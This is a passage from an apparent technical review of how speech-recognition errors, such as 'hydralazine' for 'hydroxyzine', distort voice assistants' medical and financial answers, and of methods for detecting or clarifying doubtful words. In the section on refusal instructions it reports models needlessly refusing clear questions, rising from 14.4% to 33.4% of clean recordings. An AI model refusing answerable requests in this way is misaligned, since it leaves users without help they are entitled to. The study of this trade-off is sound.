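| Context restores the word | Whether the antihistamine they take for itching is safe with their other tablets | "hydraulic scene" | Correct advice about hydroxyzine |
| The error doesn't matter | When the pharmacy closes, because they need to collect the drug | "hydralazine" | The right closing time |
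| Visible failure | Whether the drug is safe with their other tablets | "hydraulic scene" | "I don't know a medicine with that name" |
| Fluent wrong answer | Whether the drug is safe with their other tablets | "hydralazine" | Advice about a blood pressure drug |

The danger of a recognition error depends on the question as well as the wrong word. "Hydralazine" does no harm in the question about closing time but could do serious harm in the question about other tablets. A user who sees that the assistant has failed can repeat the question, but a fluent wrong answer gives them no reason to. Most accuracy scores treat these two outcomes as equally bad, so they are only a rough guide to safety.

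### Later turns and tool calls

Suppose the assistant gives advice about hydralazine and the user then asks, "Can I drive after taking it?" Even if the recognizer gets every word of this question right, "it" refers to hydralazine in the text the language model receives. The reply would probably leave out the drowsiness that hydroxyzine causes. The user doesn't need to repeat the drug's name, so the recognizer has no second chance to get it right. The assistant's first reply probably contains the wrong name too, which makes the mistake look even more like an established fact.

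A tool call can expose the error or make it more convincing. If the assistant fetches the user's medication list and finds hydroxyzine but no hydralazine, the mismatch is a good reason to doubt the transcript. If it sends "hydralazine" to a drug interaction database, the database returns accurate information about the wrong drug, and the reply is then backed by a reputable source.

Similar errors can affect investment searches. *StocksTalk* (2026) describes a tool that turns spoken requests into database queries for finding shares. Recognition errors, particularly in numeric thresholds, were the main obstacle in noisy conditions. Suppose someone asks for companies whose share price is less than fifteen times their earnings per share, and the system transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". The query still runs and returns a list of real companies, many of them far more expensive relative to their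 earnings than the user wanted.

### What people did with wrong answers in 2018

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues studied how people act on an assistant's medical answers. They gave 54 native English speakers written scenarios about medicines and emergencies. The participants asked Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant for help in their own words, then said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause.

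Participants decided on an action in only 168 of 394 tasks. Of those actions, 49 (29%) could have harmed someone, including 27 (16%) that could have been fatal.

Few of these cases can be confidently blamed on speech recognition. Bickmore and colleagues analysed the causes of 44 harmful cases and put only one in a category that mentions misrecognition. They held the user solely responsible in 20 cases, the assistant in 13 and both in 11. In the most common pattern, with nine cases, the user left out part of the problem and got a correct answer to an incomplete question.

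The count of one case is probably too low. In another case, a participant told Siri about a man who had held his chest and fallen down. Siri transcribed this as "I saw a guy Watertown in old is Jensen found out". The participant then asked a simpler question, about what to do if "a guy falls down", and got advice on helping someone after a fall. The researchers classified this as a case where an assistant's failure led the user to drop information, but it began with a recognition error. The case also shows that even a visible failure can lead to a dangerous answer if the user shortens the question.

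Bickmore and colleagues also kept recognition errors down by admitting only native speakers, because the assistants had misrecognized non-native speakers so often in a pilot.

Alexa failed at 92% of its tasks, and only two of its answers led to potentially harmful actions. Siri failed at 22%, but 27 of its tasks led to potentially harmful actions. Participants were also more willing to follow Siri's recommendations. All three assistants predate large language models, so these rates don't apply to current products. But current assistants answer far more of the questions people ask, so people have more right and wrong answers to act on.

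### How much of a damaged question a language model can recover

In the Korean study mentioned earlier, Jung and Choi measured how far language models can make up for recognition errors. They took 1,500 questions from KorQuAD, a reading test that pairs each question with a passage containing the answer. A synthetic voice read the questions, and the researchers added background noise at seven levels. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed the recordings. Four language models then answered each question using the transcript and a typed copy of the passage.

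The table gives F1 scores for some of the noise levels, which are in decibels (dB). At +20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

| | Typed question | +20 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB | Share of typed score kept at −10 dB |
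| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters wrong in transcript | none | 3.5% | 6.9% | 25.8% | 49.8% | |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.663 | 0.654 | 0.636 | 0.556 | 0.469 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.819 | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.666 | 0.518 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.849 | 0.839 | 0.824 | 0.710 | 0.580 | 68% |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.839 | 0.718 | 0.586 | 67% |

All four models kept about 99% of their score in the lightest noise and an average of 67% in the heaviest. The stronger models did not keep a larger share, which suggests they were no better at repairing damaged questions. SOLAR had the lowest score on typed questions but kept the largest share in the heaviest noise. EXAONE gave the best answers at every noise level, so a better model is still worth having, but it did not make up for the recognizer's errors.

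The passage probably explains much of how any model kept two-thirds of its score when half the characters were wrong, because a short text contains only a few things that anyone would ask about. Jung and Choi did not test how well the models could guess from the passage alone. Someone who asks a voice assistant about a drug usually supplies no such passage.

The 99% is also less reassuring because it is an average over questions that were mostly transcribed well. On the 1,206 single-character errors described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 score of only 0.647. This is slightly below its score on the whole test at −5 dB, when about a quarter of all characters were wrong, although the two sets of questions differ. Its scores were surprisingly similar when the wrong character was in a content word (0.643) and when it was in a grammatical particle (0.677).

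A calculation with invented numbers shows why a better language model can't always help. Suppose a recognizer writes "hydralazine" for 5% of people who say "hydroxyzine" and for 95% of people who say "hydralazine", and that three times as many people ask about hydroxyzine. When the transcript reads "hydralazine", the probability that the user said "hydroxyzine" is:

(3 × 0.05) / (3 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95) = 14%

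Even a perfect language model would choose hydralazine here, and it would be wrong about one time in seven. If the user's medication list includes hydroxyzine but not hydralazine, and this makes hydroxyzine 50 times as likely as hydralazine before the user speaks, the same calculation gives hydroxyzine a 72% probability. The list helps because it adds information about this user, whereas a larger model has only the same transcript.

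### Warning the model about errors

A simple warning that the transcript might be wrong did little to help the models in Jung and Choi's tests. They added a note to the prompt saying that the question came from a speech recognizer and might contain errors, and asked the model to infer what the user had meant. Averaged over the seven noise levels, the note changed the F1 scores of the two 32-billion-parameter models by less than 0.006. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.008 and SOLAR's by 0.037.

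This is roughly what we would expect from the calculation above. The note applies equally to every word, so it doesn't indicate that "hydralazine" is wrong and "tablets" is right. It may also make a weak model more likely to change correct words, which could explain SOLAR's result. Jung and Choi tested only one wording, which included an instruction to infer the meaning, so the result doesn't show whether a warning would make a model more likely to ask the user.

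The study used one synthetic voice, included no questions with digits, and relied on language models that are old and small by current standards. Newer models may be better at working out obvious garbles such as "a tour of staten", but there is less reason to expect improvement when the wrong word is plausible.

### The same questions in speech and in text

Another way to measure how speech affects accuracy is to give one model the same questions in speech and in text. In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) did this with 500 medical exam questions and gpt-realtime, an OpenAI model that takes in sound directly. It was 3.4 percentage points less accurate in speech than in text, equivalent to 17 more wrong answers.

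When the questions began with a line such as "I'm really scared about this", the gap was 5.1 points. The difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that fear makes recognition worse. The voice was also synthetic, and a frightened person would speak less clearly. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-realtime in January 2027, and its newer models may have a different gap.

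Speech reduced performance more in tests that depend on specialist terms. *S³-Bench* (2026) tested speech models on scientific terminology, abbreviations and special expressions. Nearly all did worse than the text models they were built on, most by more than 5% and two by more than 10%.

*PARSA-Bench* (2026) shows how much the task affects how far performance drops when a model gets speech instead of text. It tested one model, Qwen3-Omni, in Persian. On reading comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, accuracy was 92% with speech and 98% with text. On multiple-choice questions, it was 40% with speech and 59% with text. On picking out exact names, the F1 score was 0.14 with speech and 0.37 with text. The researchers' explanation is that a model can follow the gist of imperfect speech but can't reproduce exact words it didn't recognize. A question about a drug requires both abilities,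 and if the assistant gets the drug's name wrong, understanding the rest of the question may not help.

These gaps reflect more than mishearing. Training a text model to process sound may weaken its other abilities, and a long exam question may be harder for a model to use as a recording than as text. A developer could separate these causes by comparing the model's answers when given a correct transcript, the recognizer's transcript and the recording. No published study seems to have put the same financial advice questions to one model in both speech and text.

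### Do language models smooth over recognition errors?

Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, argues that a language model makes recognition errors harder to find. If a doctor says "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and the recognizer writes "hypotension" (low blood pressure), the model typically writes a fluent paragraph about low blood pressure without flagging the word. A reader who skims the paragraph would notice a typing mistake but miss this error, and would have to go back to the recording to find its cause.

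Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so someone who tells a voice assistant they have hypertension and asks whether they can take it should get a warning. If the transcript reads "hypotension", the reply could leave out that warning and still look like sensible advice for someone with low blood pressure.

Hua gives no measurements to support the argument, but there is good evidence that recognizers make this kind of swap. O'Kane and colleagues, for example, found "hypothyroidism" transcribed as "hyperthyroidism". Language models also clearly write fluently about whatever condition they are given. But nobody seems to have measured how often a current model would question "hypotension", or how much harder such errors are for readers to spot than ordinary typing mistakes.

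The closest evidence is the noise test by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, in which mild, steady noise raised the number of unsafe clinical notes from 37 to 74 out of 272. The language model that wrote the notes still put 93% of the patients in the same urgency category as before, so checking only those categories would have missed most of the damage.

One noisy transcript changed severe pain "for the last two hours" to "the last two days", which could make an emergency look less urgent. The instructions required the model to support safety-critical statements with exact quotations from the transcript. This protects against invented symptoms but doesn't catch transcription errors, because the model can accurately quote a transcript that is wrong about the patient.

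Background voices did far more damage than steady noise. With background voices at the mildest level tested, 67% of the notes were unsafe. In one example, the transcript gained a question about blood in the patient's stool and the sentence "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug). A television in the same room as a voice assistant could have a similar effect.

These results support the claim that small recognition errors can pass into well-written text and change its meaning. They don't show that the language model made the errors harder to notice, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare how easily readers found errors in the notes and in the raw transcripts. A clinical note also differs from advice, because the model writing a note has to record what was said, whereas an assistant could reply that something in the question looks odd.

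Language models can also introduce reversals. *AI_LectureNote* (2026) used them to tidy transcripts of medical lectures in Korean and English. They correctly changed "Annihilation" back to "Inhalation" in a lecture on anthrax, but they left "lipocyte" in place of "lymphocyte" and changed a passage on preventing hypokalemia (too little potassium) to one on preventing hyperkalemia (too much). These examples are illustrations, so they can't show whether the models fix errors or introduce them more often. Still, an error in an assistant's reply may have come from the language model even when the recognizer was right.

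### What direct audio changes

Jung and Choi compared Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes audio directly, with a cascade that used the closely related Qwen2.5-7B. Across the seven noise levels, Qwen2.5-Omni gave exactly the right answer to an average of 5.5 more questions per 100 than the cascade (an exact-match gain of 0.055).

Direct access to the sound is probably only part of the reason the audio model did better. It had an F1 score of 0.850 on clean recordings, while the text model scored 0.819 on perfectly typed questions. Those questions had no transcription errors, so avoiding such errors can't explain the gap. The audio model may simply have been better at this test, perhaps because of its additional training.

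A fairer way to judge the effect of noise is to compare each system with its own score on clean recordings.

| Noise level | Audio model | Cascade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +5 dB | 99% | 98% |
| 0 dB | 96% | 94% |
| −5 dB | 86% | 82% |
| −10 dB | 74% | 64% |

By this measure, direct audio made a clear difference only in the heaviest noise and little difference in moderate noise. The difference could matter for a call from a roadside but probably not from a quiet bedroom. Jung and Choi tested only one audio model and describe the comparison as preliminary.

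A larger comparison found no benefit from audio. *IHBench* (2026), which measures how well voice agents recover from interruptions, tested 15 model configurations with both recordings and transcripts. For each of six versions of Gemini, the two results were within two percentage points. The nine open models did about 8 points better with transcripts on one measure and 6 on another. This doesn't directly contradict the Korean result, because a recording can only beat a transcript that has lost information. But it suggests that direct audio isn't an improvement by itself, and that the best models at least no longer do worse with it.

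With direct audio, the model can also respond to the voice as well as the words, a risk that a transcript mostly avoids. In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen (2025) gave six models 170 clinical cases as typed text, transcripts and recordings in synthetic voices. The transcripts had an average word error rate of 6.4%. The table shows how often each model recommended surgery when it had to answer immediately.

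| Model | Typed text | Transcript | Recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 19.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 21.2% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 97.6% | 14.8% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 11.2% | 5.3% | 20.6% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 53.9% | 26.5% | 88.8% |

Recordings made some models recommend surgery more often and others less often. Transcripts also changed the rates, in one case from 97.6% to 14.8%, which seems too large a drop for a few wrong words to explain. The models were not good at the task even with typed text, where their accuracy ranged from 56% to 76%, and when a model's confidence is low, its answer may change for trivial reasons. Most of the differences shrank when the models had to identify the likely illness first. All six models are more than a year old.

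The speaker's apparent age had an effect too. For the same cases, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 85% of recordings with young voices and 74% of those with old voices. Identifying the illness first removed the differences between male and female voices, but five of the six models still gave different recommendations for young and old voices. A developer who replaces a cascade with direct audio therefore needs to test for age effects, for example by having people of different ages ask identical questions about a drug.

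A model that takes audio directly still has to decide which drug the person named. If a passing lorry drowns out the end of "hydroxyzine", that sound is missing from the recording too, so the model has to rely on context and on how common each name is, as a recognizer does.

### Is the transcript on the screen what the model heard?

In a cascade, the language model receives the transcript, so if "hydralazine" appears on the screen by mistake, the model received the same wrong word. With an audio-language model, the text on the screen may come from different software.

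OpenAI tells developers that, with its Realtime models, a separate process transcribes the user's speech. The transcript is off by default, and OpenAI describes it as "guidance of input audio content rather than precisely what the model heard". In OpenAI's developer guide *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the transcript reads "I had otoo accident", but the assistant correctly replies about an auto accident.

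Google's Gemini Live may behave similarly. In a forum post titled *Gemini Live API*, a developer reported saying "My wifi doesn't work" and getting the transcript "My wife isn't well", followed by a correct reply about the wifi. This is one user's account of one model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the transcript from its Nova Sonic model as "the model's understanding of the user's speech", which implies a closer link between transcript and reply but doesn't guarantee that they always agree.

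In both examples of a mismatch, the transcript was wrong and the reply was right. A correct transcript with a wrong reply would be more dangerous. If the screen shows "hydroxyzine" while the model answers about hydralazine, a user careful enough to check the screen will trust the answer more. Some participants in the 2018 study said they trusted Siri because it displayed their question. Bickmore and colleagues concluded that displaying the recognized words was not enough to prevent harmful errors, even though Siri used the same transcript it displayed.

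A wrong transcript can also cause harm even when the model has understood the user correctly. OpenAI warns that errors spread if developers use the separate recognizer's transcript to trigger tool calls or pass it to other parts of the system. Its guide suggests asking the Realtime model for a transcript in a second request. In OpenAI's examples, this costs three to five times as much as the separate recognizer if the model receives only the latest recording, and 16 to 22 times as much if it receives the whole conversation. The second request should reduce mismatches, but the model processes the recording again and could interpret it differently than it did for its reply.

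A developer who needs to know which drug the assistant acted on should save its tool calls as well as the transcript. If the model sent "hydralazine" to the interaction database, the advice was about hydralazine, even if the screen showed a different drug.

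## Testing whether the assistant notices a doubtful input

Suppose a door slams as someone names their medicine, and the microphone records "Can I take fifteen milligrams of", a bang, and "with my other tablets?" Anyone who plays the recording can tell that a word is missing, and a good assistant should ask which medicine the person means. When the speech recognizer substitutes a plausible word, such as "hydralazine" for "hydroxyzine", the transcript has no gap. The assistant can detect the error only from the audio, the context (for example, if the person mentions itching) or an outside record such as a medication list.

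In an example from *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026), Whisper wrote "see you soon" when someone dictating medical notes had said "seizure". Gemini 2.5 Flash left the phrase alone when it received only the text, but corrected it when it also received the recording. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the instructions for the text-only test discouraged such a large edit, but nothing in the words "see you soon" suggests a seizure.

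Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, measured how common such hidden errors are. They ran a version of Whisper on about five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, then judged every substitution by hand. They found that 26.5% of substitutions changed the meaning but made sense in context and sounded like the original words. About half made no sense in context, so a language model would have some chance of noticing them.

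A recognizer can also turn unintelligible audio into a plausible sentence. The recordings contained 69 stretches that the linguists couldn't make out. The recognizer wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking the omission. In a cascade, the bang in the hydroxyzine question could reach the language model as the name of a drug. Errors are also hard to catch by ear. Harrington and colleagues, who have extensive phonetic training, missed several in their first rounds of review.

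### Masking the words that hold the answer

*Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether audio-language models notice a gap. Each model receives a recording and a typed question about it. In one recording, a speaker says "My favorite food is pasta, what's your favorite food?" and another replies "I like steak the most." The model must name the second speaker's favourite food.

The researchers made the question unanswerable by matching the answer's text ("steak") to the audio and replacing that part with white noise. Human listeners checked that the answer was gone. In a control version, the noise covered a minor word such as "the", so the question was still answerable. A model that refused whenever it detected noise would do badly on the control.

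Competence, *C*, is the share of questions a model answered correctly when the answer was audible. For repair, *R*, each reply to a masked recording earned 1 point if it identified what was missing and asked for it, 0.5 for a generic refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 for anything else. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

EAR = (2 × C × R) / (C + R)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A model that answers every intact question and never notices a gap scores 0, while an ordinary average would give it 50. The table shows five of the seven models. The first dataset contains short conversations, and the second has longer recordings with more difficult audio.

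| Model | Short: C | Short: R | Short: EAR | Long: C | Long: R | Long: EAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 77.2 | 65.7 | 11.2 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8 | 14.2 | 23.7 | 39.5 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 40.6 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 53.5 | 5.4 | 9.8 |

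Refusals earn half a point, so the repair score is not the percentage of gaps that a model asked about. Gemini's 63.0 could mean that it asked for the missing word 63% of the time and guessed the rest, or that it asked 26% of the time, refused 74% of the time and never guessed. Its 11.2 on the longer recordings is less ambiguous, because at least 77% of its replies earned nothing even if all its points came from refusals.

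Most models' combined scores rose substantially when the researchers widened the noise to cover the words around the answer as well. This suggests that the models often miss short gaps, which is a problem for medical questions because "not" or a drug name takes a fraction of a second to say. Telling the models to write a transcript before answering had small and inconsistent effects.

GPT-4o judged all the replies, including its own, which could have biased the scores in its favour. The gap was always in the recorded evidence, while the typed question was complete. With a voice assistant, the gap is more often in the question, and "fifteen milligrams of … with my other tablets" may be easier to recognize as incomplete. Newer models have replaced all seven models tested, so the scores are a poor guide to current products.

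### Newer products and human voices

No published study seems to have repeated this masking test on the current voice products. The closest is *InteractionBench* (2026), which tested each system with 52 questions during long conversations. Gemini Live passed 46, GPT-Live 44, a cascade 39 and GPT-Realtime 35. The three commercial products flagged 23 of 30 nonsense questions, compared with 4 of 30 for three open models. The commercial products are therefore much more likely than the open models to catch a garble such as "hydraulic scene". All seven systems were also tested on questions about information the user had never given. These were the hardest, and the systems handled only 40% of them properly.

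*EVA-Bench* (2026) grades voice agents on whether they allow for mishearing. The agent should clarify doubtful names, codes and values before it changes a record or does something irreversible. For a simple lookup, it only has to clarify if the lookup fails. The lookup rule is sensible for airline bookings but weak for medicines, because a search for "hydralazine" succeeds even if the user named a different drug.

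The voice used in a test can change the result greatly. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) asked models typed questions about recorded passages, some of which didn't contain the answer, and told the models they could say when it was missing. When a synthetic voice read the passages, a cascade of Whisper and a small Qwen model answered only 2.5% of the unanswerable questions. With human readers and different questions, it answered 67.7% of the unanswerable ones, about the same as Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model (69.8%).

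To find out how much of this was due to the voice, the researchers asked the same 214 questions about synthetic and human recordings of the same passages. The cascade answered 11.1% of the unanswerable questions with the synthetic voice and 65.9% with human voices. Qwen2-Audio's rate did not change significantly. The recognizer made more errors with the human readers, in one case transcribing "Monterey" as "Ontario". Presumably it's harder for a language model to tell that a passage lacks a fact when the names in it are wrong. The models are small and old, but a developer who tests a newer assistant only with synthetic voices could also underestimate this problem.

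### Telling the model to refuse

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. The warning prompt that Jung and Choi tried barely changed their models' answers, but an explicit instruction to refuse can have a larger effect. In the tests with human voices, Qwen2-Audio answered 94.0% of unanswerable questions without permission to say "I don't know" and 69.8% with it.

Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorPrompt*, looked at what such an instruction costs. They gave three audio-language models multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. The instruction told the models to rely on audible evidence, to answer if it was sufficient even in a noisy recording, and otherwise to reply "CANNOT DETERMINE". The researchers then replaced whole recordings with silence and counted how often each model still picked an answer. They also counted needless refusals on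 clean recordings. These are the results on MMAR, one of three sets of questions:

| Model | Answered on silence: no instruction | Instruction | AnchorPrompt | Refused on clean audio: no instruction | Instruction | AnchorPrompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 35.8% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 14.4% | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 17.3% | 17.1% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% | 99.8% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

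The instruction halved how often Qwen2.5-Omni answered silent recordings, but it raised refusals of clear questions from 14.4% to 33.4%, a rate that would quickly drive users away from a medical assistant. It hardly changed the other two models' behavior, and Audio Flamingo 3 still answered silent recordings almost every time.

AnchorPrompt, the researchers' alternative, leaves the model unchanged and inserts eight learned lists of numbers between the sound and the question. During training, the unmodified model first answers each question from the clean recording. The version with the inserted numbers then learns to give the same answer when the recording is damaged, and to reply "CANNOT DETERMINE" when the recording is silent or the noise has 100 times the power of the original sound.

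The good results on silence are partly due to this training, because the test used the same two extreme conditions. A bigger concern for medical use is that the model learns to refuse only when the whole recording is missing. Even when training blanked out 80% of a recording at random, the target was still the answer from the clean recording, so the model learns to answer even if the missing part contained the one word that mattered. A developer could instead train the model to ask for clarification when only the critical term is masked.

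### What a confidence score measures

An instruction makes a model more cautious about every question, whereas a confidence score can, in principle, point to the doubtful word. Peng and colleagues calculated the baseline score described earlier from Tsallis entropy, a measure of how spread out the decoder's probabilities are:

S = (Σ pᵥ^α − 1) / (1 − α)

Here pᵥ is the probability of each fragment *v*, and α, a setting between 0 and 1, is 0.33. With a vocabulary of 1,024 fragments, the confidence score is almost exactly e^(−S). As α approaches 1, *S* becomes ordinary entropy. A lower α gives more weight to unlikely alternatives, which helps because recognizers tend to be overconfident.

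Suppose the decoder gives 97% of the probability to a fragment of "hydralazine" and 3% to the matching fragment of "hydroxyzine". Ordinary entropy would give a confidence score of 0.87, and the Tsallis version would give 0.63. If the split is 55% to 45%, the scores fall to 0.50 and 0.41. Both scores measure only how unevenly the decoder splits the probability. If the speaker said "hydroxyzine" but swallowed the middle of the word, and "hydralazine" is common in the training data, the decoder may give "hydralazine" nearly all the probability, and the wrong name gets a high score.

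Correcting miscalibrated confidence scores doesn't help to find misrecognized words. If only 70% of the words scored 0.9 are correct, a developer can change that score to 0.7, but the right and wrong words will still have the same score. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that calibrating one recognizer reduced its overconfidence but also narrowed the gap between the scores of right and wrong words. Scores also differed greatly between two recognizers and varied with the speaker's emotion, so a confidence threshold chosen using calm speech may not suit a frightened caller.

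*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) found that the confidence scores of correct and incorrect words overlapped. Because incorrect words were also rare, every threshold either missed most errors or flagged many correct words. Highlighting low-scoring words did not make people more efficient at correcting transcripts, and they did not find it helpful.

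Commercial confidence scores also need some care. Google Cloud warns developers that its confidence field is "not guaranteed to be accurate" and may be missing, in which case it reads 0.0. A program that takes 0.0 literally would treat a word with no score as certainly wrong. In an example from Google Cloud's *Specify word-level accuracy confidence levels*, "Brooklyn" and "Bridge" have the same score, 0.98762906. Before relying on a product's word scores to find a misheard drug name, it's worth checking that they differ from word to word.

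Another approach is to measure the language model's uncertainty by having it answer the same question several times. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they differ. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) found that semantic entropy worked better for audio-language models than scores based on word probabilities, at least on general questions about sound. On unanswerable questions, the best method varied by model.

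Nesterenko and colleagues found that semantic entropy was almost no better than chance at predicting which unanswerable questions Qwen2-Audio would answer. Its AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a good one, was 0.506, where 0.5 is chance. For 92% of the questions, all ten attempts had the same outcome, usually the same made-up answer. An assistant with "hydralazine" in its transcript would be just as consistent and give ten answers about hydralazine.

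A small program that read the model's internal state before the model replied did better, with an AUROC of 0.773. This figure is uncertain because the test had only 25 examples of the rarer outcome, in which the model did not make something up. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a closed model don't have.

### "Could not hear" and "did not know the word"

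Peng and colleagues trained separate detectors for two causes of error, because each requires a different request. If noise covered the word, the assistant should ask the user to repeat it or move somewhere quieter. If the recording was clear but the word wasn't in the recognizer's vocabulary, repeating it probably won't help, and the assistant should ask for the spelling. When both detectors flag the same word, the system treats it as missing from the vocabulary.

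Each detector is a small network that takes the recognizer's internal state as input. To train the one for unknown words, the researchers ran the recognizer on clean recordings and marked each fragment that belonged to a substituted or inserted word. To train the other, they added noise, echo, a second voice or other damage to clean recordings and marked whatever changed in the transcript. A third detector checks for deletions in the slices of sound for which the decoder produced no text, so it can flag a missing "not" even though there is no word to score.

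The table compares the detectors with the entropy score. Recall is the share of wrong words that a method flagged. The researchers set the entropy threshold so that both methods flagged almost the same share of correct words.

| Recordings | Correct words flagged | Recall, entropy | Recall, detectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance calls, clean | 4% | 23.66% | 57.96% |
| Accented English, clean | 1% | 13.26% | 39.38% |
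| Finance calls, damaged | 10% | 41.57% | 52.26% |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 1% | 7.37% | 29.72% |
| Podcasts, videos and audiobooks | 5% | 26.02% | 29.70% |

The detectors more than doubled recall on clean finance calls, where the main difficulty was specialist vocabulary, but they had been trained on other recordings from the same finance and accent collections. The last two rows come from collections they had not been trained on. On the larger and more varied of these, the detectors were barely better than entropy. A developer would probably need to train such detectors on medical speech before using them for medicines.

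The detector for unknown words had a recall of 70.26% on finance calls and 47.98% on accented speech, counted by word fragments rather than whole words. An assistant that relied on it would therefore protect people with accents less, and they often face more recognition errors already. The deletion detector found 92% of deletions when part of the recording was silent, but only 24% in an echoing room.

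The researchers then connected the detectors to a language model that could ask the user up to three rounds of questions. Another language model played the user, using a synthetic voice. Asking questions reduced the word error rate from 17.6% to 12.1% on noisy finance calls and from 6.1% to 4.7% on Indian-accented English. On newspaper text read aloud, asking questions was no better than having a language model correct the transcript once on its own.

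Clarification also improved the final answers. On two sets of spoken instructions with damaged sound, a language model's ratings of the replies rose from 75 to 83 out of 100 on one set and from 69 to 83 on the other. With perfect transcripts, the ratings were 87 and 84. Clarification still helped when the simulated user became vague and impatient. When the simulated user replied in the original speaker's Indian accent instead of a clear standard voice, the reduction in word error rate was about a third smaller. No real people took part, so the study can't show how many users would put up with three rounds of questions.

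### How many of the flags are right

A detector can flag very few correct words and still be wrong most of the time it raises a flag, because correct words are so much more common. If *p* is the share of fragments that are wrong, *r* the detector's recall and *f* the share of correct fragments it flags by mistake, then the share of flags that are right, called the precision, is:

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

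On clean finance calls, *r* was 70.26% and *f* was 1.78%. The table applies those rates to 10,000 fragments.

| Fragments that are wrong | Wrong ones flagged | Correct ones flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 703 | 160 | 81% |
| 5% | 351 | 169 | 68% |
| 1% | 70 | 176 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 178 | 4% |

With the same detector, about two in three flags are correct when 5% of the fragments are wrong, but fewer than one in three are correct when 1% are wrong. A developer who switches to a better recognizer will therefore have fewer errors but a larger share of pointless questions, unless the detector improves too.

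False alarms add up over a sentence. If the hydroxyzine question takes 20 fragments and false alarms are independent, a perfect transcript has a 30% chance of containing at least one flag (1 − 0.9822²⁰). If the assistant ignores flags outside the dose and drug name, which might take six fragments, the chance falls to about 10%. Precision may also improve, since recognizers get drug names wrong more often than ordinary words. This assumes that the detector doesn't raise more false alarms on rare names, which a developer should measure.

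*Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) reports recall at a fixed precision for recordings of meetings and dinner parties made with distant microphones, in which 16% to 25% of transcribed fragments were wrong. Even with so many errors to find, a threshold at which 70% of the flags were right caught only 10% to 49% of the errors, depending on the recordings. A threshold with 50% precision caught 37% to 80%.

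Their detector did better than an adapted version of the one by Peng and colleagues, which caught at most 11% of errors at 70% precision. But Parashar and colleagues left out its unknown-word detection because they wanted to find only errors that a clearer repetition would fix. In meetings, asking for repetitions removed 16% to 23% of word errors but required roughly five interruptions for every minute of speech. The replies in this study were simulated too.

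None of these studies reports recall for plausible substitutions separately, and a good overall figure could come mostly from catching obvious garbles. To measure recall for plausible substitutions, a developer could record many people asking about easily confused drugs and keep the recordings in which the recognizer wrote the name of another real drug. The developer would count how often the assistant questions the name, first with the transcript alone, then with the recording, and then with a medication list. The correctly transcribed recordings would show how often it asks needlessly. An assistant that confirms every critical value doesn't need to notice which ones are doubtful, and *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tested newer voice models with and without instructions to confirm every such value.

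## Correcting the transcript without asking the user

Asking users to confirm every critical value takes their time, so developers usually first try to correct recognition errors in the background. The easiest way is to give the recognizer the likely words in advance.

### Vocabulary hints

A vocabulary hint is a word or phrase that the developer sends with the recording so that the recognizer is more likely to choose it. In the formula for older recognizers, a hint raises P(W), the probability of the word before the audio is taken into account. Google, Amazon, AssemblyAI and Deepgram offer some version of vocabulary hints, according to *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026).

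Google Cloud's *Introduction to model adaptation* gives an example in which the recognizer wrote "I own a day" for the name "ionity". The recognizer got the name right once the developer listed it with a boost of 10, a weight with a practical maximum of 20. Google Cloud warns that raising the boost can also make the recognizer transcribe phrases that nobody said.

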